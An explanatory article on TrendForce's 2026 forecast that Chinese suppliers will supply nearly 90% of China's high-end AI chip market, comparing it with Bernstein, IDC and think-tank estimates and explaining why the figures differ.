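# The forecast that Chinese AI chips will supply 90% of China's market

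## The forecast and the market it describes

On 10 August 2026, the Taipei-based market research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Companies use AI chips to build and run artificial intelligence models, and China used to buy most of them from abroad, mainly from the American company Nvidia. In 2024, chips from Nvidia, its American rival AMD and other foreign vendors still had about 63% of China's market for AI servers, the data-centre computers that hold such chips, according to TrendForce figures in SMM's *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025).

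The US and Chinese governments have since worked against those imports. The United States applies export controls, which require a licence to sell certain chips or chipmaking tools to China, and Beijing presses Chinese companies to buy from Chinese designers. How far the two policies together have pushed out foreign chips is disputed. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's summary of a Reuters story, reports that the research firm IDC still put Nvidia's share of the market at 34% in the first half of 2026.

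### AI chips and their buyers

An AI chip, more exactly called an AI accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models in a data centre. A model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, and using it requires huge numbers of multiplications and additions. An accelerator can handle thousands of streams of this arithmetic at once, compared with a few for an ordinary central processor.

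AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model from data by adjusting the model's numbers over and over, which for a large model can occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for users, for instance to answer a question typed into a chatbot. Each request is a small job by comparison, though a popular service receives enormous numbers of them. A chip can therefore be useful for inference but a poor choice for training, where the links between chips and the reliability of the whole cluster matter as much as the speed of each chip.

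Most accelerators are either GPUs or in-house chips. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), who set out IDC's server categories, describe a GPU (graphics processing unit) as a processor specialised for rendering images, animations or video that can also take over general computing work. Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs to anyone who may legally buy them. An in-house chip is an accelerator that an internet company designs mainly for its own use. The industry calls it an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) because it is designed for a narrower range of tasks. Google's TPU is the best-known example, and in China Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all have such chips. The usual motive is to use electricity more efficiently. Power supply limits how fast data centres can grow, and a chip designed for one company's workload does more work per watt, as the chip industry association SEMI explains. Another motive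 in China is to depend less on American suppliers.

The industry uses the terms "GPU" and "ASIC" loosely. TrendForce describes China's new supply as "domestic GPUs + proprietary ASICs", and by "domestic GPUs" it evidently means chips from independent Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon. IDC, in the figures that AdValorem relays, classifies both companies under non-GPU accelerators. TrendForce's two groups are distinguished more by who sells and who uses the chips than by how the circuits work.

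Most chip designers don't own factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. The strongest accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. Joining the processor and the stacks into one unit is a separate, demanding step called advanced packaging. A shortage at any of these stages holds up the finished chip. A "domestic" chip here means one that a Chinese company designed, wherever its parts come from, so a 90% domestic share could still include substantial foreign content.

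TrendForce does not define "high-end" in the free part of its August article, but in an earlier press release it observed that high-end AI chips rely heavily on HBM, while mid-range products mostly use graphics memory, a cheaper kind (TrendForce, 2025). If the firm uses the same distinction here, the forecast covers a narrower market than "AI chips" suggests. *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* (MPAK, 2026), a news item on the Russian site iXBT, mentions that Nvidia plans to sell the RTX Pro 5000, a professional graphics card with graphics memory, in China. Chinese companies could use such cards for AI, but under this definition the cards would not count against the 90%.

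The largest buyers are China's internet companies. TrendForce follows four of them: ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects their combined capital spending to rise by more than 80% in 2026, with the biggest increase at ByteDance, which is investing in large AI data centres, its own ASICs and clusters of GPUs. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), which contains this forecast, also forecasts that nine big American and Chinese companies will together spend over $886.7 billion, with the five North American ones accounting for nearly 90% of it. That leaves roughly $90 billion or a little more for the four Chinese companies to cover buildings, power and memory as well as accelerators.

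Buyers outside this group are smaller and more varied. TrendForce News' *China's AI Chip Makers Make Waves* reports that Cambricon deployed its products on a large scale at financial as well as internet companies in the first half of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, many of whom were evaluating accelerators from Cambricon and its competitor Hygon. Government projects add to demand, and the state can directly favour domestic chips for them.

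### What TrendForce wrote and what the headlines made of it

The forecast appeared in a TrendForce newsletter article, *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). According to its subtitle, domestic solutions are "on track to capture nearly 90%" of the high-end market in 2026. The article appeared more than seven months into the year, so the forecast was partly an estimate of what had already happened. Only the title, subtitle, two paragraphs and a list of topics are free to read. The part on how the supply of high-end chips is changing, which would presumably contain any breakdown of the 90%, is for paying subscribers.

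The free text also doesn't give the unit. A share of a chip market can be measured in chips, revenue or computing power, and these shares can differ widely when one supplier's chips are more expensive and faster than another's. The best clue is in TrendForce's *Global Capex Rises as China Builds AI Autonomy* (2026), a paid report from late July to which the August article refers readers. Its public table of contents lists an item called "Distribution of China's High-End AI Chip Shipments". The 90% is therefore most likely a share of chips shipped, in which a modest Chinese accelerator counts the same as a far more powerful one from Nvidia.

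Eight days later, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, in Tom's Hardware, brought the forecast to a wider public. Anton Shilov dropped "nearly" and "high-end" from the headline and opening sentence, which turned a claim about one tier of the market into a claim about all of it. The headline also names Cambricon and Huawei as the expected winners. Shilov took that from DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology publisher with its own research arm; the free part of TrendForce's article names no winners. The difference in source matters less because TrendForce had itself ranked the same two companies as the leading domestic suppliers in June. Listing Cambricon first is more misleading, since DigiTimes's own forecast for 2026 gives Huawei more than half of the domestic market, far ahead of Cambricon.

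The same article prints a table of 2025 market shares and credits it to TrendForce, though the text beside it credits the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. The table gives Nvidia 55% and AMD 4%, which leaves about 41% for everyone else. That matches IDC's count for 2025, as Reuters reported it in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Together, the table and the headline suggest a rise from 41% to 90% in a single year. TrendForce's own figures for 2025 put Chinese suppliers and in-house chips together at 66%, which would make the rise about half as large.

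Tom's Hardware also reports that TrendForce expects shipments of high-end AI processors from Chinese companies to grow by more than 83% in 2026. This figure is also missing from the free text. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* likewise applies it to Chinese companies' shipments, but MPAK reports 83% growth for China's whole AI chip market.

The difference is large. If China received 100 chips in 2025 and the domestic share was 66%, then 66 were domestic and 34 foreign. Growth of 83% lifts the domestic chips to about 121. If these are 90% of the total, the total is about 134 and the foreign chips have fallen to 13. The whole market then grows by a third, while foreign supply shrinks by some 60%. On MPAK's version, the total would rise to 183 chips, 165 of them domestic, and Chinese companies would have to ship two and a half times as many as the year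 before. These results are approximate, because the starting share comes from TrendForce's figures for AI servers, which may differ from those for high-end chips, but they show how much the forecast depends on foreign supply falling.

### Three forecasts for the same year

TrendForce had already published two forecasts for 2026. The first came on 9 December 2025 in its *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), just after the US government approved exports of the H200, an Nvidia chip stronger than anything Chinese companies made. The second came from a TrendForce conference in Shenzhen, which Deng (2026) covered for the South China Morning Post in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*.

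| Published | Market described | Chinese suppliers | In-house chips | Foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | High-end AI chips, 2026 | about 50% | not given | nearly 30% |
| June 2026 | AI servers, 2026 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| June 2026 | AI servers, 2025 (for comparison) | 46% | 20% | 34% |
| August 2026 | High-end AI chips, 2026 | nearly 90% for all domestic chips | within the 90% | not given |

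Much of the forecast's apparent jump from 50% to 90% in eight months, shown in the third column, comes from changing categories. The December figures add up to only about 80%, and TrendForce did not say who would supply the rest. It is most likely in-house chips, because the December text mentions them separately from those of Chinese chip makers and the missing fifth is close to the 23% TrendForce assigned them in June. With in-house chips included, the forecast for all domestic chips comes to roughly 70% in December and 79% in June.

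Even then, the three numbers are not directly comparable. The June figures cover AI servers, which may well include machines with mid-range chips, while the December and August figures cover only high-end chips. That difference could account for some of the gap between 79% and nearly 90%. Still, the forecast share for foreign chips clearly fell. In December TrendForce expected imports such as the H200 and AMD's MI325 to take nearly 30% of the high-end market, and in August it left little more than 10% for foreign chips of any kind. Press reports that give Nvidia and AMD "10%" got that figure by subtracting 90 from 100.

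One earlier TrendForce forecast can be compared with the firm's later figures. In May 2025 TrendForce expected foreign chips to fall to about 42% of China's AI server market that year and Chinese suppliers to reach 40%, according to SMM. A year later, it put the 2025 shares at 34% and 46%, so it had underestimated the speed of the change, by about eight points on the foreign side. Because both sets of figures are TrendForce's own, the comparison shows only that the firm has had to raise its figure for Chinese suppliers' share before, not that its way of counting is right.

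TrendForce does not appear to have changed its view since August. Its news service, which works separately from the research team, repeated "nearly 90%" when it covered Cambricon's first-half results. TrendForce's public list of reports on the subject, *AI Server / Data Center*, runs to 16 October 2026, and no title on it announces a new Chinese share. One of the paid data sheets, the latest dated 1 October, could still contain a revision.

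### TrendForce's reasons

The August article opens with the H200. Reports at the time suggested that China might ease its restrictions on importing the chip, but TrendForce wrote that its supply chain checks showed deliveries to be "highly uncertain". This is the largest change from the previous winter. In December the firm had expected Chinese buyers to acquire the H200 aggressively if sales went ahead, and I-Connect007's *Top Eight CSPs' CapEx to Surpass $710B in 2026* carried a TrendForce estimate that the chip would be a key part of ByteDance's AI servers. Both predictions were conditional on the two governments allowing the trade.

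The Chinese government has also encouraged the use of domestic chips this year, according to TrendForce, which expects the policy to favour suppliers with high potential and increase their share. The freely available text does not describe the policy instruments. Deng reports that at the June conference Frank Kung, a research manager at TrendForce, similarly attributed the growth of in-house chips to geopolitical uncertainty and Beijing's push for self-reliance.

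TrendForce's remaining reason is that China's domestic industry is maturing in advanced foundry processes, advanced packaging and thermal management, which carries heat away from densely packed chips. Cooling matters more as Chinese companies turn to supernodes, groups of accelerators linked so tightly that they work as one large machine. Several of these companies showed supernodes at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July.

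This last reason is the hardest to reconcile with the firm's other publications. In December TrendForce wrote that scarce foundry capacity and limited access to HBM were holding back both Chinese chip makers and in-house designs. According to the public summary of TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, access to advanced manufacturing, HBM and packaging "remains severely constrained", and the gap between the demand for computing and its supply keeps widening. In the August text, TrendForce describes foundries and packaging as maturing and leaves HBM off its list.

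The two assessments can both be true, because market share is a proportion of sales and doesn't measure demand. Suppose Chinese companies want 200 accelerators, domestic suppliers can deliver 90, and only 10 come from abroad. The domestic share is then 90%, and half the demand is unmet. If another 50 foreign chips came in, the domestic share would fall to 60%, even though domestic factories were making as many as before.

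## Three views of how far Chinese chips have replaced foreign ones

Analysts broadly agree that Chinese accelerators have taken a large part of the market from Nvidia since 2024, but they disagree about how much foreign supply is left and how much a high domestic share matters. TrendForce and the brokerage Bernstein describe the replacement as nearly complete. IDC counts more Chinese chips than foreign ones but still ranks Nvidia as the largest single supplier. Several American research institutes look instead at how much computing power China can get in total, and on that measure a rising domestic share may mean little more than that imports have stopped. These views overlap, because some of the best evidence that China's total computing power is constrained comes from Bernstein's figures.

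### Replacement as nearly complete

Besides TrendForce's figure of nearly 90%, the most widely quoted numbers come from Bernstein, which sells research to investors. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market was 66% in 2024 and expects it to be about 8% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease*. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports Bernstein's estimate for 2025 as about 40%. Huawei had roughly the same share that year, and Bernstein expects it to reach about 50% in 2026.

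Bernstein forecast a larger share for foreign chips than TrendForce did. KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* reports that Bernstein put the Chinese companies' combined share at around 80%. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reports that Bernstein expected AMD to take most of the rest, about 12%, and outsell Nvidia in China. TMTPost published that forecast on 5 December 2025, days before the US government approved exports of the H200, so Bernstein made it without counting on the H200.

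#### How Bernstein models supply and demand

Bernstein compares, in dollars, what Chinese buyers want to spend with what suppliers can deliver. The summary of its report *中国AI芯片大报告* (July 2025) shows this comparison for a single year.

Bernstein first projected that buyers would spend $39.5 billion on AI chips in 2025, 37% of it on domestic ones. That April, the US government restricted the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, and Bernstein subtracted $16.8 billion of lost sales. By July, Nvidia could expect to sell the H20 again, but Bernstein added back only $10.5 billion because Nvidia would have about four months left to restart production and deliver. Bernstein also added $2.8 billion for the B30, a planned Nvidia chip with lower specifications, and $1.5 billion for the extra sales that Chinese vendors had gained from the ban.

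These steps give $37.5 billion. Bernstein's own total was $37 billion, and the difference probably comes from AMD's sales, which Bernstein estimated at about $1 billion. Supply would then fall $2.5 billion short of demand. Before the H20's return, Bernstein had expected a gap of $12.6 billion.

By the same numbers, domestic vendors' sales come to about $16 billion, or 43% of the total, and AMD's to 3%. That leaves 54% for Nvidia, exactly the 2025 share that TMTPost reported in December, so Bernstein's shares measure revenue, not the number of chips sold. The Associated Press's lower figure of 40% for Nvidia looks like a later revision. Most likely, the H20 never returned in the expected volume because Beijing urged Chinese technology companies not to use it.

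For later years, the result depends mainly on how fast Chinese companies can expand production. Diakov's *China AI Chip Market* reports Bernstein's figures for 2025, 2027 and 2028. The 2026 figure comes from a forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. Both sources are secondhand, but they agree on output in the three years they both cover.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
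| Demand from Chinese buyers | $37 billion | not given | $69 billion | $88 billion |
| Output of Chinese companies | $16 billion | $19 billion | $39 billion | $91 billion |
| Output as a share of demand | 43% | not given | 57% | 103% |

The last row measures self-sufficiency, which compares domestic output with all the chips buyers want, not just the chips they get. This is why Bernstein can expect Chinese companies to make 80% of sales in 2026 but meet only a little over half of demand in 2027. By 2028 it expects them to sell $82 billion of chips at home, or 93% of the market, with some output left over for export.

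Bernstein has already pushed back its date for the end of the shortage. In July 2025 it thought supply could catch up with demand by 2027. In its later figures, the shortage lasts through 2027 and supply meets demand in 2028.

#### What Nvidia and Huawei say

In May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei and advised investors to expect nothing from future approvals of advanced chips, according to Forkast. Mujtaba reports in *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* that Huang has also put Nvidia's share in China at zero. Huang told the Associated Press that it was about 95% before the export controls.

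Huang knows better than any outside analyst what Nvidia sells, but he has a reason to present the loss as total. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly complained that US policy forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei, and that complaint carries more weight if Nvidia has nothing left there. His figure of zero more plausibly describes Nvidia's sales of its leading chips than the number of Nvidia chips arriving in China, since IDC found hundreds of thousands of them in the first half of 2026.

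Huawei's head, Eric Xu, said around the end of September 2026 that the company had overtaken Nvidia, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report based on a story in The Register. Huawei acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect and relied on the figures it could obtain. Overtaking Nvidia is a much smaller achievement than replacing it, since Huawei would be ahead with, for example, 35% of the market against Nvidia's 30%.

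A better argument for near-complete replacement is that Chinese buyers now have their own reasons not to return to foreign chips. Xu concedes that Chinese accelerators are less powerful than imported ones, but says their supply is guaranteed. A company that spends years building its software around a chip may well prefer a slower one it can still buy next year. ServerNews reports that Nvidia's first H200 deliveries to the region made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter. He Hui of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that "China now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities."

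Chinese chip designers naturally go further. Zhang Jianzhong, who runs the GPU company Moore Threads, promised at a product launch that there would be "no more need to wait for advanced products from overseas". Some evidence also comes from buyers. TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* cites a Reuters report that ByteDance has been in talks to buy inference chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX.

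### A Chinese majority with a large foreign remainder

IDC estimates how many accelerators each company ships to China, and it gives Nvidia a far larger share of the market than Bernstein or TrendForce do. The 2025 figures come from Khaleej Times. Those for the first half of 2026 come from an IDC report that Reuters saw in October, as summarised in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

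| Supplier | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| AMD | 160,000 (4%) | not reported |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 (7%) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 (3%) | 4% |
| Hygon | about 80,000 (2%) | 3% |
| All suppliers | about 4 million | about 2 million |

In 2025 Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million cards, or 41% of the total. The press reports on 2026 don't give a combined Chinese share, but it can be estimated. The five Chinese companies in the table add up to 47%, and Nvidia has 34%. The remaining 19% belongs to AMD and smaller Chinese suppliers, six of which IDC tracks. If AMD kept its 4% share from 2025, the Chinese share was about 62%. Chinese companies would have missed a majority only if AMD and other foreign vendors had about 16%, four times AMD's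 share the year before.

IDC agrees that Nvidia's position is eroding quickly. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from the first half of 2025, while nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers shipped more than a year earlier. But IDC's count is very hard to reconcile with TrendForce's foreign share of 10% for 2026 as a whole. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19% this year, to about 4.8 million. Nvidia's 678,000 chips from the first half are 14% of that, so the foreign share in IDC's market would be above TrendForce's figure even if no foreign company had shipped anything after June. Either one of the firms is wrong or they are counting different things.

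IDC's figures make Huawei's claim more believable than it first appears. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% year on year to 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, so it shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 1 million for the second half of that year. Over the same three half-years, Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to about 500,000 and then to nearly 600,000. If both trends continued, Huawei would have passed Nvidia in the second half of 2026, at about the time Xu said it had.

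Other forecasts also point to a moderate Chinese majority. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put the domestic share above half in July. It also reports that the companies training the most advanced models still rely on Nvidia, which is the main reason to expect foreign chips to remain. Goldman Sachs forecasts a domestic share of just over 50%, but its unit and method are unclear, so the forecast adds little to IDC's count.

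Morgan Stanley expects Chinese chips to replace foreign ones more slowly than Bernstein does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, the bank forecasts that domestic companies will supply around 86% of China's demand by 2030, in a market of roughly $67 billion. Bernstein forecasts 93% by 2028. Morgan Stanley estimates this year's domestic sales at about $21 billion, close to Bernstein's $19 billion. The two disagree more about how quickly Chinese companies will grow after that and how much their customers will want to buy.

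#### What buyers plan to spend

A Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives at Chinese companies suggests an even more gradual change. The companies were spending 30% of their accelerator budgets on domestic products and planned to raise this to 46% over the next 12 months, Gao (2026) reported in July in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*. On that plan, foreign suppliers would still receive more than half of the spending in mid-2027.

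The survey is a weak guide to the whole market. Sixty companies are a small sample, and a handful of internet companies buy a large part of China's accelerators. Executives may also plan to buy foreign chips that never arrive, and the survey report forecast that Nvidia's share would shrink as the H20 became harder to find. The survey measured spending rather than the number of chips. If a foreign chip costs twice as much as a domestic one, a company that spends 46% of its budget on domestic chips gets 63% of its chips from domestic suppliers. That adjustment brings the executives' plans close to IDC's count, but still far below 90%.

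The Chinese government's target also leaves some room for imports. According to Gao, Beijing plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. Projects may well exceed that minimum. But if the state asks for 80% in data centres it directs, private companies that prefer Nvidia are unlikely to have reached 90% unless they were forced to.

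#### Chips that arrive unofficially

The official trade may also be only part of the foreign supply. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China despite US restrictions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) bases part of the case on customs records. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese data. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, a price that fits few products other than AI servers.

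Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026, which is large compared with the $19 billion that Bernstein expects Chinese companies to sell. The trade figure includes ordinary servers, as well as the many components of AI servers other than accelerators. But even if accelerators made up only half of the value, they would be worth more than the roughly $5 billion of foreign chips in Bernstein's forecast for the year. Counting only official sales could therefore overstate the domestic share considerably.

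### A high share of a constrained total

A country can reach a 90% domestic share without making many more chips if its imports fall sharply. In a hypothetical case, China imports 60 accelerators and makes 40 in one year, then imports 5 and makes 45 the next, which raises the domestic share from 40% to 90%.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | 60 | 5 |
| Domestic chips | 40 | 45 |
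| All chips | 100 | 50 |
| Domestic share | 40% | 90% |

The domestic share rises from 40% to 90%, while buyers get half as many chips. Nearly all of the change in share comes from the fall in imports from 60 chips to 5. The share would still have risen to 89% if domestic output had stayed at 40. If imports had stayed at 60, the five extra domestic chips would have raised the share only to 43%, and Chinese factories would have had to make 540 chips to reach 90%.

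Bernstein's figures show a milder version of the same pattern. The forum post by gotodistance gives Chinese companies 58% of the market when they sold $16 billion, which implies total sales of about $28 billion. That share fits Nvidia's 40% in 2025. For 2026, domestic sales of $19 billion at a share of 80% imply a total of about $24 billion. Diakov reports that Bernstein expects Huawei to earn about $12 billion from half the market, which gives the same total. On these numbers, the domestic share rises by 22 percentage points, but Chinese companies' sales grow by only about a fifth. Foreign sales fall from about $12 billion to $5 billion, and the whole market shrinks by a seventh, although Bernstein expects demand to grow fast.

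IDC's data show that the number of chips China receives has kept rising while Nvidia's share has dropped. The growth rates that Radar Digital reports imply that China received about 1.9 million accelerators in the first half of 2025 and 2 million a year later, and IDC expects faster growth in the second half of 2026. Whether computing power also rose depends partly on which Nvidia chips IDC counted, and 凤凰网 notes that IDC doesn't specify this. The claim that China's supply is shrinking is therefore doubtful. It is much more likely that supply is growing, but more slowly than it would if buyers could import freely.

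Almost everyone in the industry agrees that there is a shortage. Rui Ma of the consultancy Tech Buzz China told the Associated Press in June that demand in China still exceeded supply. Xu admits that Huawei can't make enough chips even for its customers in China. SMIC, China's largest foundry, expects the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Che and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). IDC expects the number of accelerators to grow 19%, far less than the 80% or more that TrendForce expects for the big internet companies' capital spending, though that spending covers more than chips.

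#### The comparison with Nvidia's output

The analysts who take this argument furthest are involved in Washington's debate over export controls, and they compare Chinese supply with Nvidia's worldwide production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is the clearest example. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and finds that Huawei's computing power would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips would improve and increase in number faster. It also argues that demand for computing is growing exponentially, so China's shortage will become "more acute over time, not less".

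The think tank called these assumptions very aggressive because 800,000 was double the highest public estimate for 2025. IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei chips for that year. Outsiders had badly underestimated Huawei's production, but the conclusion still holds because the calculation assumed 800,000 chips.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, reaches a similar result with newer data. It converts each company's production into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI concludes that China's expansion of memory production "will not be enough to catch up to Nvidia by 2030".

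Neither institute disputes TrendForce's forecast or needs to. Huawei could have most of the Chinese market and still make a few percent of what Nvidia makes, because its market share depends on what other companies are allowed to sell in China and its output relative to Nvidia's doesn't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, explains why relative output matters more to supporters of the controls. It says the controls are aimed at AI rather than the chip industry itself, and that together with American industrial policy they are meant to "widen the absolute compute gap".

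Comparing Huawei's production with Nvidia's is a weak way to measure China's own market, because Nvidia supplies the whole world and Huawei makes only about half of China's domestic chips. China could meet all of its companies' demand and still have far less computing power than the United States. Bernstein forecasts roughly that for 2028, which wouldn't contradict Epoch AI.

Those who see replacement as nearly complete can also argue that the change of supplier will outlast the shortage. Developers who can't buy Nvidia chips adapt their software to Huawei's, and they may stay with Huawei once supply recovers. Huang has made this argument himself. Zuhair, in *China’s AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*, quotes him on Huawei's plans to spread its technology abroad: "the sooner you get there, the sooner you build the ecosystem on top". If he is right, a 90% share of a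 small market in 2026 could be very valuable in 2030. But this depends on Chinese output growing faster than demand, which Bernstein expects but the Council on Foreign Relations does not.

### Where the views part

The dispute comes down to six questions:

- What should analysts count? The domestic share changes with the unit and with the treatment of mid-range, in-house and smuggled chips.
- Will foreign chips be able to enter? Both governments would have to permit large sales of the H200 or its successors, and Bernstein's 8% for Nvidia leaves little room for that.
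- How many chips can Chinese factories make? For Bernstein's shortage to end in 2028, domestic output has to grow almost fivefold in two years.
- Can Chinese chips do the work of Nvidia's? If they are good enough for inference but not for training the largest models, some buyers will go on looking for Nvidia chips whatever the official policy.
- Which Chinese companies gain? Huawei has 28% of the market in IDC's count and about half in Bernstein's forecast, which leaves very different amounts for its domestic rivals.
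- What does a high domestic share say about US export controls? It looks like a failure if the aim was to keep China dependent on American chips, and it is compatible with success if the aim was to limit China's total computing power.

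## Why the analysts' figures differ

The analysts' figures for 2025 already differed before TrendForce published its 90% forecast. TrendForce put foreign suppliers' share of China's AI servers that year at 34%, as Deng reports, while IDC put their share of accelerator cards at 59%. Both figures are for a year that was already over, so different expectations about the future can't explain the 25-percentage-point gap.

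Tom's Hardware credited a 2025 table to TrendForce, but the numbers are IDC's, so readers who rely on it can miss this disagreement. Tom's Hardware's earlier *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* and The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* both credit the numbers to IDC.

The domestic share is the number of Chinese cards divided by the total number of cards. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards in 2025 and about 2.36 million foreign ones. If IDC's Chinese count is right and those cards were 66% of the market, as TrendForce's figures imply, the whole market was 2.5 million cards and only 850,000 of them were foreign. If IDC's foreign count is right instead, Chinese companies must have shipped about 4.6 million cards to reach 66%, nearly three times what IDC found.

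Bernstein's revenue estimates suggest that the main disagreement is about the foreign chips. Bernstein put 2025 sales of Chinese chips at $16 billion, or about $9,700 for each Chinese card in IDC's count. It later put Nvidia's sales at roughly $11 billion, or 40% of the market, which comes to only $5,000 for each Nvidia card in IDC's count. Nvidia's chips are unlikely to have cost half as much as Chinese ones, so IDC's Nvidia total probably includes many cheap cards, or many chips whose sales Bernstein left out.

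### What goes into the count

Press reports often mix up chips and servers. Reuters, in the story that Khaleej Times carried, described IDC's 41% as a share of the "AI accelerator server market", but 1.65 million is 41% of 4 million cards, so IDC was counting cards. TrendForce's figures for 2025 refer to AI servers, and the firm may have counted whole machines. That would raise the Chinese share if Chinese servers held fewer accelerators. If every foreign server held eight, Chinese servers would have to average just under three for foreign suppliers to have 59% of the cards but only 34% of the servers. Some inference servers are that small, but Huawei's training servers also hold eight, so this can explain only part of the gap.

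Analysts could also count chips differently. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, combines two processors in one package, so one analyst could count it as one accelerator and another as two.

#### High-end chips only

TrendForce's forecast covers high-end chips, which are a large part of its AI chip total but not all of it. In its *AI Server Industry Analysis*, TrendForce expects 65% of high-end chips and 53% of all AI chips worldwide to use liquid cooling in 2026. Both rates can be right only if high-end chips are at most about 82% of the total, so at least about 18% of the world's AI chips are not high-end. The proportion in China could be quite different.

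A narrower category raises the domestic share only if it excludes a larger proportion of the foreign chips than of the domestic ones. In a market of 64 domestic and 36 foreign chips, if half of each group is mid-range, removing the mid-range chips leaves the domestic share at 64%. To reach 90% while counting all 64 domestic chips, an analyst could include only seven of the foreign ones. This makes it hard to explain TrendForce's high figure by a narrower category, because Nvidia's data-centre chips are mostly high-end and many Chinese accelerators are not.

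The two firms' growth forecasts also suggest that they are describing different markets. In December TrendForce expected China's high-end market to grow by more than 60% in 2026, while IDC expects all accelerator shipments to grow by 19%. The forecasts are only loosely comparable, though, because TrendForce's December figure assumed that Nvidia could sell the H200.

#### In-house chips

Analysts can count in-house chips as domestic, count them separately or leave them out. Leaving them out of TrendForce's June forecast for 2026 would lower the domestic share from 79% to 73%, because the independent domestic suppliers' 56 points would be divided by 77 rather than 100.

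IDC counts Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin among the Chinese suppliers, which has a smaller effect on the figures. The two companies had a combined 11% share in the first half of 2026. 金证研's *AI芯片行业* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news outlet, puts the domestic share of IDC's total for that period at about 64%. Without the two companies' chips, it would be 60%. It is also hard to separate in-house supply from outside sales, because both companies sell chips to outside customers as well as supplying their owners.

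#### GPUs only

The lowest figures for China's self-reliance cover only general-purpose GPUs. 金证研 reports that Chinese companies supplied 2% of these in 2022, 3.2% in 2023 and 3.6% in 2024. The forecasts in the same series are 6.5% for 2025, 9.6% for 2026 and 31% for 2029. A separate series for inference GPUs rises from 1.3% in 2022 to a forecast 37.9% in 2029.

Such figures usually come from market studies that chip companies commission for their share prospectuses. 金证研 credits them only to "public information" and doesn't give the unit, so they are a weak basis for any conclusion about 2026. The series evidently has actual figures up to 2024 and forecasts after that, so it misses the rapid change of the past two years.

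The analysts' figures probably differ mainly because they cover different kinds of chips. IDC counted 991,000 GPUs and 1.016 million other accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Radar Digital. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped 95% of the non-GPU accelerators, so a GPU-only share leaves out China's most successful chips. A 64% domestic share of all accelerators is about 1.28 million chips. If nearly all the non-GPU accelerators were Chinese, about 270,000 of the GPUs, or 27%, were Chinese too.

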